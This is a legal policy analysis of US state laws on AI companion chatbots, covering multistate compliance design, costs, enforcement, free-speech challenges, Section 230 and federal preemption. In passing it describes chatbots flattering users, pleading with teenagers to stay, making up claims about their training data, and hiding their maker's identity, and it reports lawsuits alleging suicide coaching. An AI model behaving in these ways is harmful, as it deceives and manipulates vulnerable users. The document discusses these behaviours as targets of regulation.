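The simplest approach is to offer one product nationwide. The operator needs to know whether each user is a minor, but not where they are, and it tests one set of notices, filters and instructions for each age group. OpenAI has made its main changes for young users this way, without limiting them to particular states. In September 2025 it launched parental controls for ChatGPT, which let parents link their account to a teenager's, set quiet hours, turn off memory and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. In January 2026 it began to roll out age prediction, which estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the age of the account, the hours when the user is active and the age they gave. An adult mistaken for a minor can correct the error with a selfie.

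An operator that varies its settings by state keeps a table on its server that lists the reminder interval, filters and system instructions for each state and age group. The software looks up the right row when a conversation starts and logs which row it used, because the operator may later have to prove what a particular user saw.

Companies that follow each state's rules separately need to know where their users are, which is hard to determine. The act that the Connecticut General Assembly passed protects anyone who uses an AI companion "for personal use within the state". That includes a Texan on holiday in Hartford but not a Hartford resident on holiday in Texas, so a billing address isn't enough. An IP address usually identifies the right country but is less reliable for the state, especially on mobile phones, and a virtual private network can hide the user's location altogether. A cautious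 operator would apply the strictest state's rules whenever it was unsure.

Using different settings in each state also requires more testing. Twelve companion laws plus a default for the rest of the country make 13 versions, or 26 with separate settings for adults and minors. If each version needs 1,000 test conversations after every model update, the operator has to run 26,000, compared with 2,000 if it used one adult version and one minor version nationwide. The operator can vary only the outer layers by state. Few companies would train a separate model for each state, so tendencies that come mostly from training, such as flattery, will be much the same everywhere.

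The advantage of state-specific settings is that an operator can switch them off again. Apple planned age checks for new accounts in Texas because a state law on app stores was due to take effect in January 2026. When a federal judge blocked the law in December 2025, Apple paused the plan without changing anything in other states.

Leaving a state also depends on knowing where users are, and mistakes do more harm because people lose the whole service. The social network Bluesky blocked Mississippi in August 2025 instead of checking every user's age as a new state law required. The block also cut off some people outside Mississippi whose mobile networks routed their traffic through the state. The AI therapy app Ash left Illinois over the state's ban on AI therapy. A company that can't tell which users a rule covers has to either comply for all of them or withdraw the service entirely. Anthropic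 withdrew two models from all users in June 2026 because it could not sort them by nationality.

A company that excludes minors no longer needs most of the child-safety features, but it still needs an age check. Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November and limit them to two hours a day until then. It also introduced its own age-estimation model alongside an outside verification service. Anthropic requires users of its Claude app to be at least 18. An adults-only rule helps an operator most in states where its duties depend on what it knows about a user, and less in Colorado, where it has to estimate ages anyway.

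The last option is to redesign the product. Georgia and Oregon use the same three-part definition as Hawaii, so removing any one of memory, unprompted emotional questions or personal dialogue should be enough to fall outside their laws. Removing memory is the most useful change, because the Connecticut and Washington definitions also require a system that can sustain a relationship across several interactions. A chatbot that forgot everything after each conversation would probably fall outside all four laws. It might still meet California's looser definition, and it would still meet Colorado's. The operator would also have to stop users from reopening old conversations, since continuing one works much like memory.

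Removing the emotional questions is easier but could harm users. The Georgia General Assembly describes them as questions that "go beyond a direct response to a user prompt". If a student who wants help with an essay mentions in passing that they have stopped eating, a good chatbot might ask whether they are all right. An operator trying to stay outside Georgia's definition has a reason to train its chatbot not to ask.

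Some products could avoid the rules for companion chatbots by dropping only their friendliest features. Crowell & Moring warned that a "study buddy" could qualify as a companion in California if it encourages students and keeps up a conversation with them. Georgia and Washington exempt narrow educational tools that don't offer open-ended companionship.

### Did the laws cause these changes?

Judging by the dates, lawsuits and publicity seem to have mattered more than statutes, at least at first. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, and OpenAI introduced the parental controls a month later, before California's governor signed SB 243. OpenAI introduced age prediction four months before Colorado enacted its requirement to estimate users' ages.

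Character.AI's decision came 16 days after the governor signed SB 243, but the law did not require any operator to exclude minors. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators, and it was also facing lawsuits from several families. SB 243 may have added to the pressure, but it can't explain why the company went so much further than the law required.

Adam's Law later made some of these voluntary features mandatory, with different defaults. OpenAI let parents turn memory off, whereas California will require memory to be off by default for children under 16 and let only a parent turn it on. This small software change will probably have a large effect, because many parents will never open the settings. The law also stops companies from quietly removing required features once the publicity fades.

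### One assistant in six states

A company might offer a general-purpose assistant with memory to adults and teenagers in California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Oregon and Washington. By 1 July 2027, all six states' laws will be in force, including the main duties in Adam's Law. The table shows what each law would require if it applied to the assistant.

| State | Reminders that it is AI | Claims to be human | Finding out users' ages | If a crisis is severe or continues | Behaviour towards minors |
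| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | Adults: only if they would be misled, with no interval. Minors: sessions end after an hour by default | Measures to prevent them with minors, and claims to have emotions | Determine age or protect everyone | For minors: alert a parent or connect directly to a crisis line | Measures against fourteen kinds of behaviour |
| Colorado | Daily, when asked, and every three hours or by permanent notice | Must disclose that it is AI when asked | Estimate every user's age | Escalation steps | No rewards for engagement; measures against sexual content and simulated dependence |
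| Connecticut | If users would be misled: permanent label, or daily and then every three hours (hourly for minors) | Measures to prevent them with all users | No duty to estimate | Second referral, consistent with clinical best practices | Measures against romantic or sexual interaction and eight manipulative techniques |
| Georgia | Start of each session, then every three hours (hourly for minors) | Measures to prevent them with minors, and claims to be sentient | Check before sexually explicit features | Escalation procedures | Measures against sexual or romantic role-play, the same eight techniques and variable rewards |
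| Oregon | Adults: only if they would be misled. Minors: every three hours, with a break reminder | Measures to prevent them with minors, and claims to be sentient | No duty to estimate | Further intervention, based on clinical best practices | Measures against romantic interest, rewards and guilt at leaving |
| Washington | Start, then every three hours (hourly for minors) | Measures to prevent them with all users | No duty to estimate | No specific duty | Measures against explicit or suggestive content and the same eight techniques |
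| Strictest | Georgia and Washington | Connecticut and Washington for adults; no single state for minors | Colorado | Colorado on when to act, Oregon on how | California overall |

The maker could argue that it has no obligations in Georgia or Oregon, since it didn't design the assistant to simulate a relationship. Being exempt there would hardly change its national design, because Washington also requires hourly reminders for minors, and Colorado and Connecticut also require operators to do more when a crisis continues.

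Morrison Foerster (2026) places Connecticut's notice rule at the stricter end, with Washington's and Georgia's. All three set the same intervals, but Washington and Georgia are stricter because they always require a notice and don't accept a permanent label instead. An operator that gives the Washington and Georgia notices should also add Oregon's suggestion to take a break and Colorado's disclosure on request. In California, a child's session will end by default when an hourly reminder is due, so one screen could give the reminder and end the session.

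Colorado may also settle how to count the time. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), published in draft in August, would treat an interaction as continuous despite "temporary pauses in activity". A single interaction could also span several threads or chatbot profiles, so switching characters would not restart the count. The draft doesn't define how long a temporary pause can last, but a timer that counts all elapsed time would comply.

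No single state has the strictest rule on what a chatbot may tell minors about itself. Oregon also requires reasonable measures against material misrepresentations about a companion's "identity, capabilities or training data". Language models often have little information about their own training data and may make up an answer, so the developer or operator has to teach the assistant to say when it lacks that information.

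Age estimation is the one duty that an operator can't meet in every state by giving all users the broadest protection. An operator that gave every user a child's protections would comply in California but would still have to estimate ages in Colorado, judging by the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, which mentions no such alternative.

Colorado's draft rules also have the broadest trigger for escalation. They cover signs of suicide risk that recur or that reflect a "heightened level of risk", so an operator would have to act on a single severe statement. Oregon requires further intervention only if the user continues after a referral. Combining Colorado's trigger with Oregon's clinical standard would meet Connecticut's requirement for a second referral. The operator would also have to detect the harms that Connecticut, Georgia and Washington cover beyond suicide and general self-harm.

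The rules on manipulation in Washington, Connecticut and Georgia overlap heavily. The Washington State Legislature's *Regulating artificial intelligence companion chatbots* (2026) lists the same eight techniques as Connecticut's act, in the same order, and all eight appear in Georgia's. An operator can test for them with one set of conversations, but for Connecticut it would have to look separately for evidence of intent.

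### Where the stricter rule is not enough

Companies can meet most of these duties together. An hourly reminder also satisfies a rule that requires one every three hours, and a filter that blocks fourteen kinds of behaviour can include the eight that another state requires it to block. A few duties are in tension, and the operator has to find a design that satisfies both.

Estimating ages while collecting little data is the clearest example. Colorado's rules call for an estimate of every user's age. In Georgia, operators that check ages before allowing sexually explicit features must minimise the data they collect. They may not sell it or use it for anything except age verification, and they may not keep it for more than 24 hours unless the law permits longer. Read literally, the limit on use would even stop an operator from turning on protections for a user it had identified as a child,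 which can't be what the legislature meant.

The sensible reading is that the operator deletes the selfie or identity document within a day and keeps only the age group, the method and the date of the check. It then can't rerun old checks if Colorado asks how accurate its method is, so it would have to measure accuracy on a separate group of volunteers who had agreed to let it keep their data.

Georgia's limits may also make it easier for an operator to scan months of private conversations than to look at one photograph. The limits clearly apply to a selfie, but the 24-hour limit probably doesn't cover the conversations that a behavioural classifier uses, because the operator already holds them for other reasons. An assistant with no sexually explicit features may avoid Georgia's data rules altogether.

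State rules on crisis screening also appear to conflict. Colorado's draft rules would define "evidence-based method", which the state statutes do not, and would require empirical validation, including tests of the method's sensitivity and specificity. The draft's examples include the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale and the ninth question of a standard depression questionnaire, which ask people directly about suicidal or self-harming thoughts. Operators can reasonably use these questions in both states. California's rule against suicide-related content would prohibit them if read literally, but the same law requires evidence-based measurement of suicidal ideation, so that reading would make two parts of the law contradict each other.

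Colorado requires operators to have a protocol for the chatbot to "stop engaging" when a user's prompt concerns sexual conduct with minors. Stopping is plainly right when an adult wants a sexual story about a child. But a 12-year-old may raise the subject because someone is abusing them, and a chatbot that just stopped replying might discourage the child from telling anyone else. Connecticut requires measures to keep chatbots from discouraging children from seeking help from an appropriate adult. An operator could meet both rules by having the chatbot give an abuse helpline number and urge the child to tell a trusted adult before it ends the exchange.

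Operators can't use one annual report everywhere either. California's report may contain only three listed items. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, operators there must also provide any further metrics the attorney general thinks necessary to judge whether the safeguards work. Colorado's draft rules define complaints, alerts and six age categories, which suggests that the state will want counts broken down in those terms. Washington requires operators to publish the number of crisis referrals on their website and in the app, while Oregon requires a public web page by 31 December each year.

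The operator can produce all of these from one log if each entry records, at the time, the date, the user's state and age group, the type of alert and the response. The log doesn't need the user's name. Companies' totals may still not be comparable, because the California, Georgia and Washington reporting provisions don't specify whether to count only referrals within the state. One company might publish a national total and another a state total.

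A mixed design is therefore more attractive than either extreme. An operator can apply the notices, the truthful answers, the crisis protocol and the bans on manipulation nationally, because they cost little once built and most of them also benefit adults. Limits on children's daily use, such as California's, are better applied only in the states that require them. If the operator applied California's limits nationally, a 17-year-old in Ohio would have to stop revising chemistry after two hours because of another state's law.

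### What does compliance cost?

The largest published figure comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, which estimated that a ten-year pause on state AI rules would save the federal government $600 billion between 2026 and 2035. S&P Global (2025) reported that the association attributed the savings to lower procurement costs and higher tax revenue from "an AI-driven productivity boom". The figure therefore estimates effects on the federal budget rather than what companies spend on compliance, and it covers state AI rules in general, not just chatbot laws.

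A rough calculation shows how large the boom would have to be. Federal taxes come to about 17% of national output, so if the whole $600 billion came from taxes, the pause would have to add about $3.5 trillion to output over the decade, or roughly 1% of everything the country produced. The procurement savings reduce that figure somewhat. State AI laws might conceivably slow the economy that much if they seriously delayed the use of AI in medicine, banking and hiring, but an hourly reminder to teenagers could not. S&P Global lists two savings and does not subtract any harm that the state laws would have prevented.

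Official figures for the chatbot laws cover only costs to the government. In *HB 26-1263* (2026), the Colorado Legislative Council Staff expects minimal extra work for the state and no new appropriation, but does not estimate costs for businesses.

The better evidence on companies' costs is indirect and depends on how much the laws have in common. Tobey and colleagues found that the twelve companion laws share four principles: disclosure, protection of minors, crisis protocols and limits on professional claims. The Future of Privacy Forum's tracker shows that eleven of the twelve laws use a three-hour reminder interval for at least some users, while Hawaii uses one hour, though the Forum calls the landscape "increasingly fragmented". An operator that has built the timer, the referral and the tests for one state can reuse nearly all of them in the next.

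States do differ on which products they cover, what an operator must know before a duty applies, and what it must report. Most of the resulting work falls to lawyers and compliance staff, and it grows with each new law even if the software stays the same. Rules can also add work that isn't apparent from the statute, as the law firm Seyfarth warned in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026). Colorado's draft would require operators to provide notices in every language they ordinarily use with consumers, follow a recognised accessibility standard, and make notices readable on small screens. The state was due to accept comments until at least 26 October, and the rules take effect on 1 January, which leaves operators about nine weeks to build whatever the final version requires.

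The claim that fifty states could mean fifty different chatbots is greatly exaggerated for the behaviour rules passed so far. The trade group's broader worry about growing legal complexity is reasonable, but the $600 billion figure does not measure it.

### Small firms and rented models

Fixed compliance costs fall hardest on small operators. Suppose legal advice, testing and reports cost $300,000 a year. An operator with ten million users would pay three cents per user, while one with 10,000 would pay $30 per user, which may be more than it earns from each. SB 243 and the acts in Connecticut, Georgia, Oregon and Washington don't exempt small companion operators, though California gives smaller operators until 2032 to complete the audits under Adam's Law.

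Some tools are cheap or free. OpenAI, for example, gives developers free use of a moderation model that scores text for several categories of harm, including statements of intent to self-harm. A small operator could use the model to trigger a hotline link from the day its own service launches, but would still need to test it on its users' conversations.

A firm that builds on someone else's model also has less control over its chatbot's behaviour than its legal duties require. The supplier can update the model overnight, and a chatbot that used to let teenagers leave politely may start pleading with them to stay. The firm needs advance notice of updates and time to rerun its tests, or the right to stay on an older version for a while. If it rents a finished chatbot, it also needs a way to tell the supplier's system which users are minors and to receive an alert when someone is in danger.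 Without these, it can't apply the right settings or count its referrals.

The contract also has to settle who pays when something goes wrong. Orrick advises companies to review how their vendor agreements divide liability, and Baker Botts recommends checking who covers failures to detect a crisis and whether the company's insurance covers them. The division of liability matters particularly in Connecticut, where the law excludes many model suppliers and leaves the duties with the operator. Washington's definition is broader and includes anyone who "makes available or controls access to" a companion, so a supplier that hosts a finished chatbot might share the duties there.

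Oregon's rule on misrepresentation creates a problem specific to rented models. Many firms give a rented model their own brand name and instruct it not to reveal which company made it. If a teenager asks who made the chatbot and it answers that the app's owner built it from scratch, that may be a material misrepresentation about its identity. The operator can avoid the problem by instructing the chatbot to decline the question or, if the supplier agrees, to answer it truthfully.

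## Who enforces the chatbot laws, and do they survive free-speech challenges?

In some states only the attorney general can sue over a breach of a chatbot law, while in others injured users can sue as well. Contracts determine which company pays for the breach.

### Attorneys general and private plaintiffs

New York leaves enforcement of its 2025 AI companion law to the attorney general, who can seek up to $15,000 for each day of a violation. California's SB 243 gives injured users a right to sue but doesn't mention the attorney general, who would have to enforce it through the state's Unfair Competition Law. That law allows penalties of up to $2,500 each time a business breaks almost any other law.

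Oregon and Washington also allow private lawsuits, as Orrick notes. Oregon sets damages at $1,000 per violation. Plaintiffs in Washington sue under the state's general Consumer Protection Act, which requires them to show an injury to "business or property". A parent who paid for a subscription might meet that test, but a child's distress alone would not.

| Law | Who can enforce it | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
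| New York's 2025 companion law | Attorney general | Up to $15,000 per day |
| California's SB 243 | Injured users; attorney general indirectly | Users: actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. State: up to $2,500 per violation |
| California's Adam's Law | The state; children who suffer actual harm | State: up to $5,000 or $15,000 per affected child. Children: damages |
| Oregon | Users | $1,000 per violation |
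| Washington | Attorney general and users | Users: damages for loss of business or property |
| Colorado, as introduced | Attorney general | $1,000 per violation |

The Colorado figure comes from the Colorado General Assembly's February text, which treated a violation as a deceptive trade practice.

Some technology laws give a company time to fix a breach before the state can sue. Texas's HB 149, a broader AI law in force since January 2026, bans AI systems developed with the intention of encouraging self-harm, but the state's attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation. SB 243 has no such period. A grace period makes sense for a missing label, which the operator can add in a day, but much less sense for a missing crisis protocol, because the operator could wait to create one until the state wrote to it, and by then someone might have died.

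Attorneys general can demand documents before they sue and can act before anyone is hurt, but they have few staff and many other priorities. Private plaintiffs can sue without waiting for an official to act. However, fixed damages also reward lawyers for finding technical breaches that caused little harm, which is why the injury requirement in SB 243 matters.

### What a plaintiff must prove under SB 243

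Under SB 243, a plaintiff must show that the defendant operates a companion chatbot platform, that it broke one of the law's duties, and that the plaintiff suffered an "injury in fact" (a real harm to that particular person) as a result. Private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must also have lost money or property, but SB 243 does not require this, so psychological harm may be enough.

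Causation will often be the hardest thing to prove. If an operator had no crisis protocol and a teenager harmed herself after telling the chatbot she wanted to, her family would have to persuade a court that a referral would probably have changed what happened. The operator could answer that she already knew about the 988 lifeline. A missing AI notice is easier to connect to harm if the user believed the chatbot was a person, while someone who knew it was a machine would struggle to show any injury from the missing notice.

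SB 243 also doesn't define what counts as one violation. If an operator left out the three-hour reminder on 200 evenings, a child might have a claim for $1,000 if the omissions count as one violation, or $200,000 if each evening counts separately. For 10,000 such children, the total would be $10 million or $2 billion. Courts would probably be reluctant to award the larger sum for missing reminders, but the uncertainty gives companies a strong reason to settle.

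SB 243's minimum damages hardly matter when someone has died, because actual losses are far larger. The law may then be more useful as support for an ordinary negligence claim. California courts presume that a defendant was negligent if it broke a safety law, the breach caused the harm, and the law was meant to protect that kind of person from that kind of harm. A family could argue that SB 243 requires a crisis protocol to provide that kind of protection.

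### How Colorado is filling in the details

Many duties in these statutes rest on phrases such as "reasonable measures". A state agency can clarify such phrases by publishing draft rules, taking comments and adopting a final text, which binds companies as long as it stays within the statute. Colorado's chatbot act doesn't require rules, but the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, decided to write them. His office says this was partly because the act requires an annual report but doesn't specify its contents in detail.

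The act requires "technically feasible measures" to keep sexual content from minors and "reasonable measures" to prevent other harms. *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado* (Wilson, 2026) reported that parents regarded both phrases as weak. The Colorado Department of Law's proposed rules of 11 August partly address this concern. To decide what was feasible, the department would consider whether other companies already use a similar safeguard, whether one is on sale, and what the alternatives are, including "choosing not to deploy" the service. An operator therefore couldn't escape liability just by showing that no filter works well enough. This test is similar to, but milder than, the capability test in Connecticut's committee draft.

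For emotional dependence, the department would ask whether the operator had tested its chatbot with realistic scenarios involving minors, and whether the safeguards still worked after each update. The tests would cover behaviour such as encouraging secrecy or expressing loneliness to keep a child talking. This is sensible because the operator must look for failures and fix them but doesn't have to guarantee that there are none.

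The draft would also bar operators from relying only on a typed birth date to check a user's age, or from making government ID the only option. Operators would have to revise their age estimate when new evidence appeared, and couldn't treat someone as an adult on the basis of an inconclusive check.

FPF (2026) had asked the department to clarify the exemption for chatbots limited to a "narrow and discrete topic". The draft ties the exemption to bounded tasks, such as answering a billing question or scheduling an appointment.

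The draft would require operators to report their crisis referrals alongside the total number of conversations and the share of referrals that responded to a real sign of suicide or self-harm risk. These figures would make the count far more informative than California's. But the share of correct referrals accounts for false alarms and not missed cases, so an operator could improve it by using a less sensitive detector. The draft partly addresses this by also having operators report how they find cases their protocol missed.

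Some details need more work. A permanent AI label would have to be at least as large as the biggest text on the screen, which could make it as prominent as the app's own name. The first annual report would have to cover all of 2027 but would be due on 1 July 2027, halfway through that year.

Rules can also go further than the statute. Colorado's act requires operators to give minors tools to manage their privacy settings. The draft rules would also turn off memory and the use of a minor's data for training by default. Courts can strike down a rule that exceeds the agency's authority, and business groups are already preparing that argument. The department issued a revised draft on 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) welcomed some of the changes but argued that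 several provisions still went beyond the statutory text.

The department told businesses that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while they adapted. Crenshaw objected that this promise doesn't bind the department, and asked for a 12-month delay or, failing that, a formal chance to correct breaches. Other business groups complained about the short timetable at the hearing on 26 October, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*, while EPIC and two other consumer groups urged the department to strengthen the rules.

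### The cases so far rest on older laws

Kentucky's suit against Character.AI and its two founders, dated 8 January 2026, is typical. The state alleges that the company marketed its app as safe for young users while exposing them to sexual content and self-harm material, and collected children's data without their parents' consent. The state seeks $2,000 per wilful violation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026). Pennsylvania's suit over the chatbot that posed as a psychiatrist relies on a medical licensing law.

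In June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed in October (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). They accuse OpenAI of violating consumer protection laws by harming children and deceiving adults. The allegations include dangerous medical advice and coaching for suicide (AsiaOne, *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children*, 2026). The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*, 2026). OpenAI replied that many rival products lack its protections for young users and that AI policy should apply to the whole industry.

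None of these eleven states had a companion law in force when it sued. Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have passed one but cannot use it until 2027. Only New York, California and Hawaii could have brought a case under a companion law this year, and none appears to have done so. Some of the dozens of private suits against OpenAI may include a claim under SB 243, but no court seems to have ruled yet on how to interpret it. The January 2026 settlements were with families, not states.

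Attorneys general may keep using the older laws even after 2027. Consumer protection law covers almost every product, whatever its maker calls it, and the same approach has already won $942 million from Meta. Attorneys general can also use it where chatbot bills fail. Arizona's governor vetoed one, but the state's attorney general could still sue OpenAI "for Deceiving Arizonans about the Safety of ChatGPT", as the Attorney General's Office put it. However, a deception case usually depends on what the company told its customers, so a company that never claimed its product was safe is harder to sue. Companion laws apply regardless of what the company promised.

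Character.AI's bankruptcy shows another advantage of specific duties. On 14 October, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the case asking that any sale of the business protect children and users' private conversations. Character.AI's limits on minors were voluntary, so a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). A statutory duty on every operator would still bind the buyer. Bankruptcy also makes penalties less useful, since states can usually continue their lawsuits but must compete with other creditors to collect.

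### Is a chatbot's output protected speech?

The First Amendment limits how states can regulate speech. A company can use it to challenge a law before it takes effect, or to defend itself when someone sues.

Character.AI raised this defence in Megan Garcia's lawsuit over the death of her son, arguing that its users had a right to receive what the chatbot wrote. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' rights, but she wasn't prepared to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech. In her view, the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. Peart and colleagues accurately describe this as declining to rule. She did not find that chatbot output is unprotected, her decision doesn't bind other courts, and the case settled before she could return to the question.

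The argument for protecting AI output is that developers choose what a model will and won't say, somewhat as an editor does, and that users want to read the result. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that AI output is speech, not conduct, and that protecting it is better than letting the government decide what AI may say. Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, reaches the same conclusion about current doctrine but regrets how many protective laws it endangers.

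The main objection is that nobody at the company chose the chatbot's exact words. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar doubt in a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media, asking whether a platform still expresses anything if it hands content decisions to an AI tool.

The free-speech argument seems more convincing when it rests on users' rights than on the company's. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The law violated the readers' First Amendment rights, even though the foreign governments had none. By the same reasoning, someone who asks a chatbot about abortion or a war has an interest in the answer even if the chatbot has no rights. Courts will therefore probably protect much of what chatbots write, while treating some design choices, such as rewards for long sessions, as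 ordinary product features.

Another court may soon have to decide whether free-speech protections cover a chatbot company. A widow whose husband died in the shooting at Florida State University is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped the attacker plan it. She told a federal court that the First Amendment doesn't shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

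### Notices that the state requires

A company can convince a court that a chatbot law regulates speech and still lose its case, because courts review some speech rules much more strictly than others. They are lenient towards rules that require companies to give customers facts about a product. Under the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer*, a state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the duty reasonably serves an interest such as preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome. The statement "You are talking to an AI" is a very good example of such information.

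A warning that a product may be harmful is harder to defend, because the company may disagree with it. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, sued New York on 13 November over mental health warnings on social media. Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, accuses the state of forcing websites to act as its mouthpieces. NetChoice is also fighting California's warnings, and it points to a court order that blocked a similar measure in Colorado (Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*). If NetChoice wins, the part of SB 243 most open to challenge will be the required warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors, but the reminder that the chatbot isn't human should survive.

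Companies may also object to laws that require them to write reports. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making online businesses assess how their services might harm children, because the assessments forced companies to give an opinion on a contested subject. Adam's Law requires a similar assessment of chatbots, so it may face the same objection, though a company's own product is a narrower subject than all the content on a social network.

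### Why limits on speech to children face stricter review

A law that bans speech because of its subject or message normally has to pass strict scrutiny, which means the state must prove that it has a compelling interest and that no less restrictive rule would achieve it. Protecting children is a compelling interest, but children have free-speech rights too.

In 2011, the Supreme Court applied this test to California's ban on selling violent video games to minors and struck it down. The state relied on studies that linked the games to aggression, but the Court said they showed correlation, not causation. States would have the same problem defending laws on emotionally manipulative chatbots, because the evidence of harm is still incomplete.

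Courts treat sexual material differently. They have long let states keep some of it from children, and in 2025 the Supreme Court upheld Texas's age checks for pornographic websites under a more relaxed standard. Other courts may be extending this tolerance. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit sided with Ohio over its law restricting minors' use of social media, a decision that Techdirt's *Netchoice stories* attributes to moral panic. NetChoice has also challenged New York's SAFE for Kids Act, another social media law, on free-speech grounds (Dickerson (2026), in *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*).

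No trade group appears to have challenged a companion-chatbot law yet. Most of these laws are not in force, companies helped to shape several of them, and few companies want to publicly defend chatbots that flirt with minors. The detailed bans in California and New York give the industry more to object to, so the first challenge may well concern them.

### Does Section 230 cover what a chatbot writes?

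Under Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act, an online service does not count as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another" source. If someone posts a lie about a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the author but generally not Meta. State laws that conflict with this protection have no effect.

A service loses the protection when it is responsible, even "in part", for creating or developing the content. On a plain reading, a chatbot's reply is the company's own, because the company trained the model that wrote it. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested as much during a Supreme Court hearing in 2023. Companies can answer that the user supplied the prompt, that other people wrote the training text, and that the model only rearranges that text. This argument is fairly good when a chatbot quotes a web page word for word, but poor when it tells a particular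 teenager that it would miss her.

Character.AI is a mixed case because its users write many of the characters. A user's description of a character is plainly another person's content, but the model's replies in that character's voice are not.

As of October 2025, no American court had decided whether Section 230 covers AI-generated content, according to Peart and colleagues. A Munich court has since held that Google's AI search summaries are Google's own content, not just a list of links (Techdirt's *Liability stories*). German law doesn't bind American judges, but they will have to consider the same distinction.

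Section 230 may also become less useful to companies that do qualify for it. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held, in a case against Meta, that a company can't appeal immediately when a judge refuses to apply Section 230. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, warns that companies will have to fight long and costly lawsuits before they can appeal. The ruling binds federal courts in California, Hawaii, Idaho, Oregon and Washington, which are five of the twelve states with companion laws.

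### Which rules are most secure?

Requirements that chatbots disclose they are AI are the least vulnerable to legal challenge. The notices are short and factual, and Section 230 doesn't block them because the duty doesn't concern anyone else's content. Bans on chatbots claiming to be licensed therapists are nearly as safe, since the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial claims. The same reasoning should apply to bans on chatbots telling customers in earnest that they are human, but not to bans on playing a human in a story.

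The duty to show a crisis line is also fairly secure, but rules on what the chatbot writes about suicide are less so. In 2014 Minnesota's Supreme Court reviewed the conviction of a man who had posed online as a suicidal nurse and urged people to kill themselves. It upheld the state's ban on assisting suicide but struck down the ban on encouraging it, because that ban covered too much protected speech. Oregon's protocol must also prevent content that "encourages" suicide. A court would probably be more sympathetic to a rule about a commercial product than to a criminal law about what people say, but legislators could reduce the risk by focusing on instructions and on direct encouragement of a user in danger.

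Therapy bans are more vulnerable to free-speech challenges than bans on false titles, because therapists work mostly by talking. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to treat professionals' speech as a separate category with less protection. States can still argue that they are regulating treatment and that the effect on speech is incidental.

Among the rules for minors, those on sexual content have the best chance of surviving a free-speech challenge. Limits on session length are also defensible because they apply whatever the conversation is about, although they restrict a child's access to harmless speech too. New York's ban on flattery and on suggestions that a chatbot has emotions looks least secure, because it singles out particular messages with little evidence that they cause harm, and its categories are vague. A narrower rule against pressuring a child to stay, hide things or spend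 money would be easier to defend, because it targets a sales tactic more than an idea.

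## Can the federal government override state AI laws?

Congress can still override a state law that survives a free-speech challenge. This power, called preemption, comes from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which puts valid federal law above state law. President Trump has been trying since 2025 to stop states from regulating AI, but he can't preempt their laws by himself, and Congress has so far declined to do so.

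### Why preemption normally takes an act of Congress

Congress can expressly preempt state laws by specifying in a statute which kinds no longer apply. A court can also find that a federal statute displaces a state law it doesn't mention if nobody could obey both, if the state law would obstruct Congress's goals, or if Congress has regulated the subject so thoroughly that it left no room for state law. But the court needs a federal law to compare with the state one, and Congress has passed no general statute on how chatbots must behave or how developers must prevent catastrophes.

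Federal agencies can preempt state law with binding rules, but only on subjects Congress has authorized them to regulate. An executive order directs federal officials and doesn't bind states. Trump signed an order on state AI laws in December 2025. Days later, Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

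Congress's power to override state laws is also limited. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) explains that the Supreme Court has held that Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it also regulates private companies or people in that field. In practice, Congress has usually replaced the state rules it removed. When many states began considering food-labelling bills in the late 1980s, manufacturers lobbied for a single national rule. Congress wrote a strict one, which states could enforce but not change.

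### The interstate-commerce argument

The administration also has an argument that doesn't depend on a federal AI statute. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts have long inferred that states may not burden that commerce too heavily, even when Congress has not acted. Trump's order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), relies on this idea in its claim that state laws "sometimes impermissibly regulate beyond State borders".

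The leading case, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), makes the argument difficult. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, wherever the farm was. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so the law mainly changed how farmers elsewhere kept their pigs. The Supreme Court still rejected the producers' challenge, and no justice supported a near-automatic ban on state laws with effects outside the state.

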